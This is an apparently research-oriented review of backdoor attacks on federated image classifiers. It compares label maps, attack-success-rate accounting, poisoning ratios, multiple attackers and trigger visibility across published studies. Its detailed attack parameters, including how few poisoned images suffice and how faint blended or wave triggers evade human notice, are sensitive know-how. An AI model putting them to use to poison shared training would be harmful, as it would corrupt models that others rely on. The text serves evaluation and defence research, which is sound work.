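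The explanation for fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean images rarely activate, is less convincing. Wang and colleagues argue that it struggles with several targets because a stamped image must activate much the same neurons as a clean one. If so, it should do worst against the all-to-all attack, yet it cut the ASR there to 5.8%. Two of the defences missing from the table also cut the two-target attack's ASR to below 6%. The results therefore support a narrower claim that none of the six defences works reliably when there is more than one target.

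Wang and colleagues also made the attacks stronger by grouping similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and giving each group a target that a separately trained network represented very differently, such as trucks. With five targets and 0.2% of images poisoned, this raised the ASR from 50.7% to 73.0%. Averaged over different poisoning rates, the gain on CIFAR-10 was between 5 and 9 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 25.8 points with ten targets but only 5.7 with a hundred. The evidence is better for grouping similar classes than for choosing distant targets. Across 200 random two-target maps, ASR correlated with the tightness of the groups (0.51), but its correlation with target distance (0.42) was not statistically significant.

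None of these experiments used federated learning, where poisoned images tend to be a small share of all the training data (0.55% in the grid experiment of Qin and colleagues). Attacks with several targets weakened most when that share was small, so they may do worse in a federated system than the AAAI results suggest. Even so, a defence that has passed only all-to-one tests could still fail against them.

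### One name, several meanings

Names for these attacks are inconsistent because some papers count classes and others count triggers. Dao and colleagues use "one-to-one" for an attack that turns one source class into one target class. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one trigger with one target class, which also describes the standard all-to-one attack. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) defines "N-to-one" differently from *FL-PBM*, with which it shares several authors. *Sniper Backdoor* (Abad, Paguada and colleagues, 2022) calls the all-to-one design "one-to-all".

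| Term | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Dao and colleagues | One source class, one target class |
| One-to-one | *FL-PBM* | One trigger, one target class |
| One-to-all | Abad and colleagues | All classes to one target class |
| One-to-N | *FL-PBM* | Variations of one trigger, each with its own target class |
| N-to-one | *FL-PBM* | Several triggers, all with the same target class |
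| N-to-one | The MiniMax paper | Several triggers that work only when all are present |

The difference can change the result of a test. "One-to-N" attacks also have several targets, but the strength or shape of the trigger selects the target, regardless of the true class. Wang and colleagues regard such an attack as a bundle of all-to-one backdoors. Under one of the six defences, its ASR stayed below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets, while their own single-trigger attack still had an ASR of 72.5% with ten. Before comparing two results, an evaluator should write out the label map and the number of triggers for each.

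### Counting successes

The label map also determines which test images count towards the ASR, and an all-to-one test excludes images of the target class. Suppose the target class is bird, and a weak backdoor causes the model to classify 5% of the 9,000 stamped CIFAR-10 test images from other classes as birds. The ASR is then 450 / 9,000 = 5%. If the evaluator also includes the 1,000 stamped bird images, 950 of which the model classifies correctly, the result rises to 1,400 / 10,000 = 14%.

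With $K$ equally common classes, a true ASR of $A$ and a share $r$ of stamped target images that the model labels as the target, the inflated figure is

$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,A + \frac{1}{K}\,r$$

The error hardly affects the result for a strong backdoor, since a true ASR of 90% becomes 90.5% in this example. It matters more when a defence has removed almost the whole backdoor, because the inflated ASR cannot fall much below 10% while the model still recognises birds. With 100 classes, the error is at most one percentage point.

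Even with the target class excluded, the ASR includes ordinary mistakes, because a clean model will also classify some stamped aeroplanes as ships. The evaluator should therefore also report the rate for a model trained without the attack, using the same stamped test images. Karakulev and colleagues found an ASR of 8% in their aeroplane-to-ship test on CIFAR-10 under the two most effective combining rules. They did not define an ASR for training without malicious clients, so it is unclear from their results how much of that 8% came from the backdoor and how much from ordinary confusion between aeroplanes and ships.

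The ASR is calculated differently for other label maps. For a source-specific attack, it covers only stamped images of the source class, and a second rate should give the share of stamped images from other classes that the model also classifies as the target. For an all-to-all attack, no class needs to be excluded, but a prediction must match the exact class $G(y)$ to count as a success, because accepting any of the ten targets would give every model a score of 100%.

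The result also depends on which rounds are reported. In the CIFAR-10 test by Dao and colleagues where the fixed pattern averaged 58.2% over the last 30 attack rounds, its best round reached 70.5%. Under a combining rule that reverses some of the weight changes, the same attack averaged only 11.3% but reached 100% in its best round.

Dao and colleagues also found two faults in the published evaluation of Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last by changing weights that honest clients rarely alter. The evaluation used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor. A large network can memorise individual images and their labels, so a high score on those images may not carry over to new ones. The evaluation also measured a source-specific task, from class 5 to class 2 (dog to bird in CIFAR-10's numbering), although most other studies use all-to-one attacks.

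A source-specific test is legitimate, but its score is not comparable to an all-to-one score, because it covers only dog images stamped with the trigger rather than stamped images from all nine classes, from aeroplanes to trucks. The dog score cannot be converted into an all-to-one score because the results for the other eight classes are unknown. These faults make Neurotoxin's original figures poor evidence of how much it would help a standard all-to-one attack, though they do not prove that it fails.

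### How relabelling changes a client's data

False labels also change the mix of classes in the malicious client's data. If $q_t$ is the target's share of the client's images, and the attacker stamps and relabels a random share $\rho$ of them, the new shares are

$$q_t' = (1-\rho)\,q_t + \rho, \qquad q_c' = (1-\rho)\,q_c \ \text{ for every other class } c$$

Dao and colleagues poisoned 20 images in every batch of 64, so $\rho$ was about 31%. If 10% of a client's images are birds, the share labelled "bird" rises to 38%, and every other class shrinks by almost a third.

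A 38% share of bird labels would stand out if all clients had the same mix of classes, but it may not with non-IID data. If the experimenter divides CIFAR-10 by a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5 for each class, about 4% of honest clients would have at least that share of real birds. In the more skewed version of Hsu and colleagues, which uses 0.05 per class, the figure is about 11%.

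Even so, a malicious client may change the weights for "bird" much more than an honest client with the same share of bird labels. A well-trained model already classifies most of the honest client's birds correctly, so they produce a small loss and change the weights little. A stamped dog labelled "bird" contradicts what the model has learned, so it produces a large loss until the model has learned the backdoor.

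Uneven data also helps explain the appeal of the all-to-one attack in federated learning, because the attacker can use images of any class except the target. A source-specific attack from dog to bird requires the malicious client to have dog images. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 per class, roughly 23% of clients have fewer than five dogs among 500 images. An all-to-all attack needs examples of all ten classes, and a client that lacks some of them can teach the model only part of the label mapping. Several malicious clients could together cover all the classes, but only if they agree on the same mapping and trigger.

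### When attackers choose different targets

Most experiments assume that all malicious clients work together. Two papers from 2024 dropped this assumption. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* studied up to eight independent attackers, each with its own trigger and target. In *Infighting in the Dark*, Li, Zhao and colleagues tried to explain why such attackers interfere with each other.

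The conflict is easy to see when two attackers happen to use the same checkerboard, which is plausible if both take it from shared code. One labels the stamped images "bird" and the other "truck". If a share $w$ of all stamped images has the label "bird", and nothing else distinguishes the two sets, the average loss is

$$-w \log p_{\text{bird}} - (1-w)\log p_{\text{truck}}$$

It is lowest when $p_{\text{bird}} = w$. With a 60:40 split, the model would give every stamped image a 60% probability of being a bird and so classify them all as birds. The attacker targeting "bird" would have an ASR of 100%, and the other attacker would have an ASR of 0%.

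Different triggers remove this contradiction, since the model can learn a separate rule for each pattern. Li, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that one attacker usually kept the others from succeeding. Their CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, with ten selected per round. Three malicious clients targeted classes 0, 1 and 2 for 100 rounds, using faint patterns blended over the image instead of corner patches. With ordinary data poisoning, the three had an average ASR of 31.9%, and the best was 87.7 percentage points ahead of the worst. The best exceeded 90%, so the other two can have reached only 2% to 3% each. On the GTSRB traffic signs, one attacker exceeded 98% and the other two together stayed below 2%.

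Averages like these are misleading on their own, because 33% could mean three weak backdoors or one that works almost perfectly. The second case is more dangerous for the model's owner, so an evaluator should report each attacker's ASR separately.

Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict to competition for the same neurons. In their account, simple triggers all produce features unlike those of any clean class, so the attackers try to use similar paths through the network for different targets, and the strongest attacker wins. Their feature plots do show different attackers' stamped images close together. Luck may also have played a part, since each malicious client could expect only about ten turns in 100 rounds, and one with more or later turns would have had an advantage.

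Backdoors with different targets can coexist, however, so a defender cannot count on rival attackers to disrupt each other's backdoors. When each attacker used A3FL to optimise its own trigger during training, ASR on CIFAR-10 averaged 99.5%, and the best and worst results differed by only 0.2 points. Mirage, which Li, Zhao and colleagues designed for independent attackers, did equally well. It adjusts each trigger until stamped images produce features like those of the target class, so the attackers no longer compete for the same unusual paths.

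## How many poisoned samples per batch are enough

Published federated attacks poison anywhere from about 3 samples in a batch of 256 to the entire batch. These figures are hard to compare because "poisoning rate" can mean the poisoned share of one batch, of one client's data, of everything the clients train on in a round, or of all the data used in the whole training run.

### One attack, several rates

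Suppose a malicious client has 500 images, trains in batches of 64, and stamps the trigger on 20 images in each batch. Its batch share is 20/64, or 31%. An attacker who can alter only the stored data would have to stamp a fixed 31% of the 500 images. One who controls the training software can stamp different images on each pass, which Dao and colleagues call online poisoning. If the attacker picked them at random, about 85% of the client's images would carry the trigger at least once in five passes, although no batch would contain more than 20 stamped images.

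If nine honest clients with 500 images each join the malicious one, the ten clients train on 5,000 images in one pass, and about 156 of those images (3.1%) carry the trigger. If the malicious client takes part in only one round out of ten, the share over all of training is 0.31%. A paper could correctly describe this attack as 31%, 3.1% or 0.31% poisoning.

The number of different poisoned images also depends on whether malicious clients hold the same data. Ten attackers who each stamp 31% of their own 500 images have about 1,560 poisoned images between them, or 3.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. If all ten hold copies of one dataset, there are only 156 different poisoned images, but the attackers send the same number of poisoned updates. Dao and colleagues, who gave each attacker separate data, found that papers differ on this point and rarely discuss it.

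The published ratios are not always reliable either. Lian and colleagues compared nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors and found that one, on an attack inspired by secret sharing, gave the poisoned share as 50% in a table and 10% in the text. The paper by Xie and colleagues that introduced the distributed backdoor attack also lists different ratios in its submitted and final versions.

### From the batch to the shared model

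A batch gradient is an average over images, so it splits into a clean and a poisoned part. If $r$ is the poison ratio, then

$$g = (1-r)\,g_{\text{clean}} + r\,g_{\text{poisoned}}$$

Suppose $K$ clients start from the same weights, $m$ of them are malicious, and each takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$. Under equal-weight averaging, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{K}\left[\sum_{\text{honest}} g_k + \sum_{\text{malicious}} \Big((1-r)\,g_{k,\text{clean}} + r\,g_{k,\text{poisoned}}\Big)\right]$$

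The poisoned gradients together have a weight of

$$\frac{m}{K}\,r$$

If all clients have datasets of the same size, this is also the poisoned share of the images in the round. If the server weights clients by dataset size, each malicious client's share of the data replaces $1/K$.

Real clients take many training steps before sending an update, so this weight describes the training input better than the resulting update. A malicious client that makes six passes over its data while the others make two will usually send a larger update, yet it counts as one client in the average. An attacker can also increase the update's influence without poisoning more images by scaling it up before sending it.

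### Three budgets compared

Dao and colleagues run their benchmark's image tests on CIFAR-10, MNIST, FEMNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. For CIFAR-10, they divide the training images among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and the server picks ten clients at random in each round. FEMNIST keeps its natural division by writer, with 30 clients per round. CIFAR-10 clients train a ResNet-18, and clients with handwriting data train the much smaller LeNet.

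Each CIFAR-10 experiment starts with 2,000 rounds without an attacker, which brings clean accuracy to 74.0%. For the next 300 rounds, 10% of the clients are malicious, and each one the server selects poisons 20 of every 64 images. Then 300 rounds of honest training follow. The pixel triggers measure 4×4 on FEMNIST, 5×5 on CIFAR-10 and 10×10 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Dao and colleagues report three figures for each attack: the average ASR over the last 30 attack rounds, the highest ASR in any round, and the lifespan, which is how many rounds the ASR stays above 50% after the attack ends. They measure how much a defence lowers clean accuracy in separate training runs that use the defence but have no attacker.

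When ten of 100 clients are malicious, the server picks one malicious client per round on average, so the expected poisoned share of a round is 0.1 × 20/64, or 3.1%. The actual share varies widely because about a third of rounds have no malicious client and about a quarter have two or more.

Qin and colleagues used a smaller poisoning budget. Their single attacker poisoned half its images and took part in every tenth round, so the formula gives an average poisoned share of training of 0.5%. The poisoned share of the whole dataset was slightly higher, at 0.55%, because this client held slightly more data than most. The two shares are close only because the attacker took part as often as an average client. If it had joined every round, the share of training would have been about ten times as high, with the dataset share still at 0.55%.

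In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 4 of 100 clients were malicious, and they poisoned 5 of the 64 images in each batch. The server picked an average of 0.4 malicious clients per round, and about 65% of rounds had none. The expected share of poisoned images across all participating clients was therefore 0.04 × 5/64, or 0.31%, a tenth of the share in Dao and colleagues' tests.

All three groups trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FedAvg, 100 clients, ten per round and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5:

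| Experiment | Poisoned share of batch | Average share of a round | Expected malicious updates | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues | 31% | 3.1% | 300 | 58.2% |
| Qin and colleagues | 50% | 0.55% | 100 | 89.2% |
| Lian and colleagues | 7.8% | 0.31% | 80 | 87.0% |

The attack with the most poisoned images per round and the most malicious updates had the lowest ASR. This does not mean that more poison lowers ASR, because the experiments differed in other ways. Lian and colleagues and Dao and colleagues both started from a trained model, but the attackers in Lian and colleagues' experiment made six passes over their data in each round and used the four-bar trigger. The server's learning rate, the number by which it multiplies the average update before applying it, may also have affected the ASR. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate raised the ASR of their fixed pattern while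 the attack was running.

### Where the 20 in 64 comes from

Bagdasaryan and colleagues brought the practice of mixing clean and poisoned images in each batch to federated learning, adopting it from Gu and colleagues. The mixture helps the model learn to tell stamped images from ordinary ones. In their algorithm, a parameter sets how many clean items the attacker replaces in a batch, so the batch size does not change. If an attacker instead added 20 poisoned images to a batch of 64, 20 of the 84 images, or 24%, would be poisoned.

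Neither 5 nor 20 poisoned images per batch of 64 is a measured minimum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced 5 images in 64 for their pixel pattern. The figure of 20 appears in Xie and colleagues' 2020 paper. Lian and colleagues list that paper's settings as 20 of 64 for MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet but 5 of 64 for CIFAR-10. They made the same distinction, using 20 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues used 20 for CIFAR-10, four times the earlier ratio of 5 in 64.

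### Poisoning fewer images with the same trigger

A fair test of the poisoning ratio changes only the number of poisoned images, as Lian and colleagues did in a control for their study of split triggers. Four malicious clients used the complete four-bar trigger, first at the normal ratio and then on half and a quarter as many images. The number of malicious updates and their weight in the average stayed the same. The ASR values for half and a quarter in this table are calculated from the reported differences between five-run averages.

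| Malicious clients | CIFAR-10: poisoned images per 64 | CIFAR-10: ASR | Fashion-MNIST: poisoned images per 64 | Fashion-MNIST: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 87.0% | 20 | 94.4% |
| 4 | about 2.5 | 85.0% | about 10 | 87.3% |
| 4 | about 1.25 | 80.6% | about 5 | 70.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 51.5% | 20 | 29.9% |

On CIFAR-10, cutting the poison to a quarter, or about one image per batch, still gave an ASR above 80%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same cut lowered ASR by 23.6 points, even though the attackers still poisoned more images per batch than on CIFAR-10. The two tests also used different networks and different amounts of local training, so the dataset alone may not explain the difference. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the models with a quarter of the poison had an ASR 8.2 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 32.0 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than the models with the full amount, though the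 CIFAR-10 gap did not appear in every run.

The last two rows are the most informative. Four attackers with a quarter of the usual ratio train on about as many poisoned images in total as one attacker with the full ratio, but their ASR was 80.6% rather than 51.5% on CIFAR-10, and 70.8% rather than 29.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Spreading a similar number of poisoned images over more malicious updates greatly increased ASR.

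The ratio also mattered less when there were more attackers. In a separate test with 14 malicious clients, halving the poisoned images lowered the ASR by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on Fashion-MNIST. With four malicious clients, the drops were 2.0 and 7.1 points.

*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used some of the lowest published poisoning ratios: 3 images in 64 on MNIST, 2 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on GTSRB. The ASR was close to 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 right after the attack. But the number of poisoned images is a poor measure of the attackers' influence here, because there were 14 malicious clients, each of which trained on a different combination of trigger pieces and multiplied its update by 100. These clients also made six to ten local passes, compared with one or two for honest clients.

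Liu and colleagues also show how the choice of unit can change a comparison. They wanted to give their attack and a four-client split-trigger attack the same number of altered pixels. Their clients stamped two pieces per image on average, and the other attack's clients stamped one. For CIFAR-10 the calculation was

$$2 \text{ images} \times 2 \text{ pieces} \times 14 \text{ clients} = 14 \text{ images} \times 1 \text{ piece} \times 4 \text{ clients}$$

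Both sides equal 56. The budgets match in pixels, yet one attack poisons 3% of each batch and the other 22%.

### Three images in 256, with a learned trigger

*FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also tested different shares of poisoned data. The attack trains a small neural network to produce a different faint trigger for each image, and keeps training it as the shared model changes. By default, 20% of the malicious client's data carried a trigger. The attack still worked on all four datasets at 5%. At 1%, or about 3 images in a batch of 256, it kept its strength on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but weakened dramatically on FEMNIST and Tiny-ImageNet.

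These numbers do not carry over to a grid trigger. The generator learns to give a stamped image features like those of the target class, and the shared model has already learned most of the mapping from those features to the target label. It has learned no such mapping for a checkerboard. In tests by Dao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, another learned trigger, IBA, had an ASR of up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned the model at all, so part of its success came from acting as an adversarial example, which needs no backdoor.

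The count itself is also uncertain. Qiao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients, an average of 50 images each, which is less than one batch of 256. To have 3 poisoned images in a batch of 256, the malicious client must have trained on far more data than the average client. Their published algorithm also adds the loss on a group of clean images to the loss on a separate group of poisoned ones. If each loss is an average over its group, three poisoned images weigh as much in the gradient as all the clean ones together, and the batch formula with its weight of $r$ no longer applies.

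### Why a few images can be enough

In the simplified gradient calculation for the checkerboard, 5 poisoned images in a batch of 64 gave a push of 0.07 towards the target class, and the clean images gave no opposing push. One poisoned image gives a push of 0.014 in the same direction, so learning is slower.

These pushes add up over repeated passes. A client with 500 images has eight batches per pass, the last one slightly smaller. With 5 poisoned images in each batch, the network trains on poisoned images 40 times in one pass and 240 times in six. If the server selects the client again a few rounds later, the process starts from whatever the shared model has kept.

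Each additional image has less effect, because the push depends on how wrong the model still is. Once the model gives stamped images a 90% probability of being in the target class, 5 poisoned images produce a push of 5 × 0.1 / 64, or 0.008, a ninth of the earlier value. This plausibly explains the results with one and four attackers. When a client's local model has learned the trigger, more poisoned images hardly change its update, but another malicious client contributes a further update to the average.

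Lian and colleagues tested the number of local passes while they were choosing their settings. With four attackers and 5 poisoned images in 64 on CIFAR-10, the ASR was

| Local passes by malicious clients | ASR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 81.5% |
| 6 | 83.8% |

Going from four to six passes helped much less than going from two to four. Each setting was run only once, so small differences mean little. Still, the gain from two to six passes is larger than the 6.4 points the attackers lost when they poisoned only a quarter as many images with six passes. Extra training can therefore make up for a lower poisoning ratio, at least in this setting.

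Qin and colleagues found a similar effect using a faint blended picture as the trigger and pFedMe, a method that gives each client its own version of the model. When they increased the number of local passes from three to six, the ASR rose by 15%. They attribute this to pFedMe updating the shared model's weights only once per local pass, so more passes give the backdoor more chances to enter.

An attacker who controls the client's software can train for more epochs than the other clients. One who can only add poisoned images to a phone is limited to the number of epochs set by the genuine software, and may need more poisoned images to achieve the same result.

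### Why more can hurt the attacker

Raising the poisoning ratio $r$ lowers the weight of clean images in the formula, $1-r$, which reaches zero when the attacker poisons the whole batch. A client that sees only the target label can reduce its loss by predicting that label for every image, with or without the trigger. Honest clients make up for most of this across the round. In Dao and colleagues' design, 97% of the average training signal still comes from clean images.

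False labels can do more damage than the missing clean images. A dog image stamped with the checkerboard and labeled "bird" still contains fur and ears. Until the network has learned to rely on the checkerboard, the gradient also links those dog features to "bird".

Qiao and colleagues measured clean accuracy after 50 or 100 rounds of attack. A fixed square patch lowered it from 90.2% to 85.1% on Fashion-MNIST, from 61.7% to 56.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.2% to 19.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. On FEMNIST, where the attack began after 200 rounds of normal training, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. With the learned trigger, it fell by at most 1.1 points on any dataset. Both attacks used the default share of 20%, so the damage also depended on the kind of trigger and possibly on when the attack began.

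Poisoning a large share of each batch does not always noticeably reduce clean accuracy. In the experiments of Qin and colleagues, the malicious client poisoned half its data, yet clean accuracy was almost the same as without the attack. The client took part in only one round out of ten, so the nine honest rounds in between could restore any lost accuracy.

In Dao and colleagues' tests on text, by contrast, malicious clients added a trigger sentence to all their samples and scaled up their updates. A sentiment classifier's accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began. The scaling may have caused some of that drop, so the drop does not isolate the effect of fully poisoned batches.

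The second disadvantage of a high ratio is a more unusual update. Subtracting the clean gradient from the mixed one gives

$$g - g_{\text{clean}} = r\,\big(g_{\text{poisoned}} - g_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

In a single training step, the malicious client's deviation from honest training grows in proportion to $r$, so going from 5 to 20 poisoned images in a batch of 64 makes it four times as large. Over many steps the deviation is no longer proportional to $r$, because the poisoned gradient shrinks as the client learns the trigger.

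Qiao and colleagues likewise expect a low poisoning rate to make an update look less abnormal but slow the attack. Dao and colleagues say some defences missed their unscaled attack because the poisoning rate was low, although they had poisoned almost a third of each batch. Neither group measured how far the updates deviated at different rates, so the size of this effect in a real network remains uncertain.

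### Is there a general threshold?

Attacks with the same ratio of poisoned samples per batch can have very different results, so no fixed ratio separates success from failure. With 5 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in a batch of 64, the data-only pixel attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues failed, but the four attackers of Lian and colleagues reached an ASR of 87.0% without scaling their updates. With 20 in 64, Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 when the attackers sent ordinary updates over many rounds, and 99.4% when they scaled up their updates and sent them in a single round.

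The total number of poisoned images is no better as a threshold, as the comparison between one attacker and four showed, and neither is the number of malicious updates. Lian and colleagues tested a single attacker on CIFAR-10 who sent about 20 updates under each of two schedules. The ASR was 51.5% when the updates were spread at random over 200 rounds and 74.0% when they were sent in 20 consecutive rounds. With consecutive updates, honest training had less time to weaken the backdoor between them, and the last malicious update came right before the measurement.

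Changing the network can shift the result even more. With one attacker and 20 poisoned Fashion-MNIST images in 64, Lian and colleagues measured an average ASR of 29.9% for a small convolutional network and 63.9% for a fully connected network, though results varied widely between runs for both. Qin and colleagues also found a gap between the two networks they tested.

A minimum ratio therefore applies only to a particular combination of trigger, network, training schedule and number of attackers, and it also depends on the percentage required. In the four-attacker test on CIFAR-10, about 1.25 poisoned images per batch would meet a requirement of 80%, but even 5 would not meet a requirement of 90%.

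Lian and colleagues propose that researchers report a budget with five parts: the number of malicious clients, the number of updates they send, the poisoned samples behind those updates, the updates' total weight in the averages, and the number of trigger pixels. They want the amount of local training reported separately. Testing defences at several poisoning ratios would also help, since an attack with 20 poisoned images in a batch of 64 may be easier to stop than one with two.

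## How visible the trigger is, and to whom

Two attacks can poison the same number of images but differ greatly in how easily a person would notice the trigger. This matters in central training because whoever collects the data can look through it. A checkerboard in the corner of several thousand photographs would look odd, and so would a dog labelled "bird". An invisible trigger removes the odd pattern but leaves the false label, so some attackers use clean-label poisoning.

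In federated learning the server receives neither images nor labels, so its operator is no more likely to see a bright checkerboard on a training image than an invisible pattern. Qiao and colleagues therefore see no need to hide the trigger in the training data. This holds when the attacker owns the malicious client, because nobody else sees the images. If the attacker plants altered images on someone else's phone, however, the owner might notice the squares in the corner.

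Other people can see the trigger once the attacker uses it on the finished model. Qiao and colleagues point out that a person who sees the patch can tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary mistake. A moderator who reviews a photograph after a complaint would see a checkerboard, but nobody would notice it in a system that sorts millions of uploads without human review. If the operator stores the inputs, an investigator could still find the pattern later and search for other images that carry it.

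### Blends and waves

A blended trigger uses the earlier mask formula with the same value, $\alpha$, at every pixel:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,p$$

Here $p$ is the picture laid over the image and $\alpha$ is the blending ratio. Qin and colleagues used a picture of the cartoon character Hello Kitty and set $\alpha$ to 0.2. If a pixel has the value 90 and the picture is white at that point, the new value is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 255 = 123, an increase of 33 levels. A white square of the checkerboard would raise the same pixel by 165. Where the picture is black, the pixel drops to 72. At this ratio, no pixel can change by more than 0.2 × 255 = 51 levels.

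A sinusoidal trigger, often called SIG, adds soft light and dark stripes:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + A \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{W}\right)$$

In this formula, $j$ is the pixel's column, $W$ is the image's width, $f$ is the number of waves across the image and $A$ is their amplitude. Qin and colleagues used an amplitude of 20 on a 0 to 255 scale, so a pixel with a value of 90 ends up between 70 and 110, depending on its column.

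An experiment with a single malicious client compared the 3×3 grid with two other patterns. A fourth trigger added nothing to the images and relied on unusual pictures with false labels, such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 for the grid and the blend. In Ditto, each client also trains a personal model that stays close to the shared one.

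| Network and training method | Grid | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FedAvg | 89.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-18, Ditto | 85.1% | 95.6% |
| Small network, FedAvg | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Small network, Ditto | 71.2% | 76.8% |

Under FedAvg, the blend no longer leads on the small network, although the paper's text reports over 90% for the blend on both networks. On FEMNIST, again with the small network, the grid came first and the blend second. Qin and colleagues do not explain the change of order. Perhaps a handwritten character leaves the corner of its image almost uniform, so nothing there competes with the patch, while the corner of a photograph may contain grass, sky or part of a car.

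### Why a faint pattern can be strong

Consider a simple detector that multiplies the change at each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It responds most strongly when its weights have the same shape as the pattern. For weights of a fixed overall size, the response is then

$$\|d\| = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the change at pixel $i$. A checkerboard that changes nine pixels by 128 levels each gives $\sqrt{9 \times 128^2} = 384$. A wave with an amplitude of 20 has an average squared change of 200, but it has that effect on all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, so it gives $\sqrt{1024 \times 200} \approx 453$. For the blend, the part that repeats on every image is $0.2p$. If half of the picture is black and half is white, this part lies 25.5 levels above or below its own average at every pixel, which gives 32 × 25.5 = 816.

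Small changes add up to a large signal when the pattern covers the whole image. The network's design may also help, since ResNet-18 averages each feature over all positions before its last layer, which should weaken a feature that appears everywhere less than one that appears only in a corner. Random cropping also leaves most of an image-wide pattern in place.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because a detector that covers the whole image also picks up more of the image's own content. Qin and colleagues name the grid and the blend as the most successful of their four triggers, so the wave's larger total does not seem to have helped it much.

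### Scores for similarity

Researchers often replace the question of whether a person would notice a trigger with a score that compares the stamped image with the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the simplest:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared change per pixel, and a higher PSNR means the images are more alike. The checkerboard above has an MSE of 9 × 128² / 1,024 = 144 and a PSNR of 26.5. The wave has an MSE of 200 and a PSNR of 25.1. The stark square in the corner therefore has a slightly better PSNR than the faint stripes, as if it were less noticeable.

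The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images. For a window $a$ in the original and the same window $b$ in the stamped image,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ stands for the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ for the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ for the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The final score is the average over all windows, and this favours small triggers. A window of 7×7 pixels fits into a 32×32 image at 676 positions, and only nine of these overlap a 3×3 patch in the corner. Even if the score fell to zero in all nine, the average would still be 0.987.

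Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a network pretrained on photographs and measures how far apart their features are. A lower value means the images are more alike. LPIPS can detect changes in texture and structure that a pixel-by-pixel comparison does not distinguish from other changes.

Shokri Kalisa's master's thesis at TU Delft, *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning* (2023), applied all three scores to CIFAR-10 images with either a wave or a 5×5 square as the trigger. The trigger's strength is the amplitude of the wave, or the number added to each pixel of the square. At a strength of 255, the square is pure white.

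| Trigger | Strength | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 100 | 12.0 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Wave | 10 | 31.0 | 0.942 | 0.018 |
| Square | 255 | 23.8 | 0.942 | 0.018 |
| Square | 30 | 35.2 | 0.987 | 0.001 |

In Shokri Kalisa's thesis, a barely visible wave and a pure white square have identical SSIM and LPIPS scores, which may be a copying error in one of the rows. Even so, Shokri Kalisa concluded that the scores penalise large triggers too heavily compared with small ones, and that none captures the full complexity of human vision. The thesis suggests asking people to judge the images instead, though their judgements would also be biased.

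Computing all three scores also requires the clean original. Someone inspecting an input at test time usually has only the stamped image and must judge whether it looks wrong by itself. Faint stripes might pass for the effects of a poor camera or heavy compression, but a sharp checkerboard would not.

### Weak in training, strong in use

Most experimenters stamp the same pattern on training and test images. Shokri Kalisa varied the wave's strength separately for the two sets, using FedAvg, evenly divided data and one malicious client that poisoned half its images. The ASR values in this table are approximate.

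| Training strength | Test strength | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 20 | 20 | 90–95% | 95% | 35% |
| 10 | 10 | below 50% | 80% | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | at most 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A model trained on a strong wave usually failed to respond to a weak one, but a model trained on a weak wave responded fully to a strong one. The exception was CIFAR-100, where training on the weakest wave never produced a backdoor. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, the ASR was about 90% when training and testing used the same strength and about 100% when training used a weaker wave. The gain was about five points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100. The method mainly helps faint triggers, because an attack that already reaches 100% with equal strengths cannot improve.

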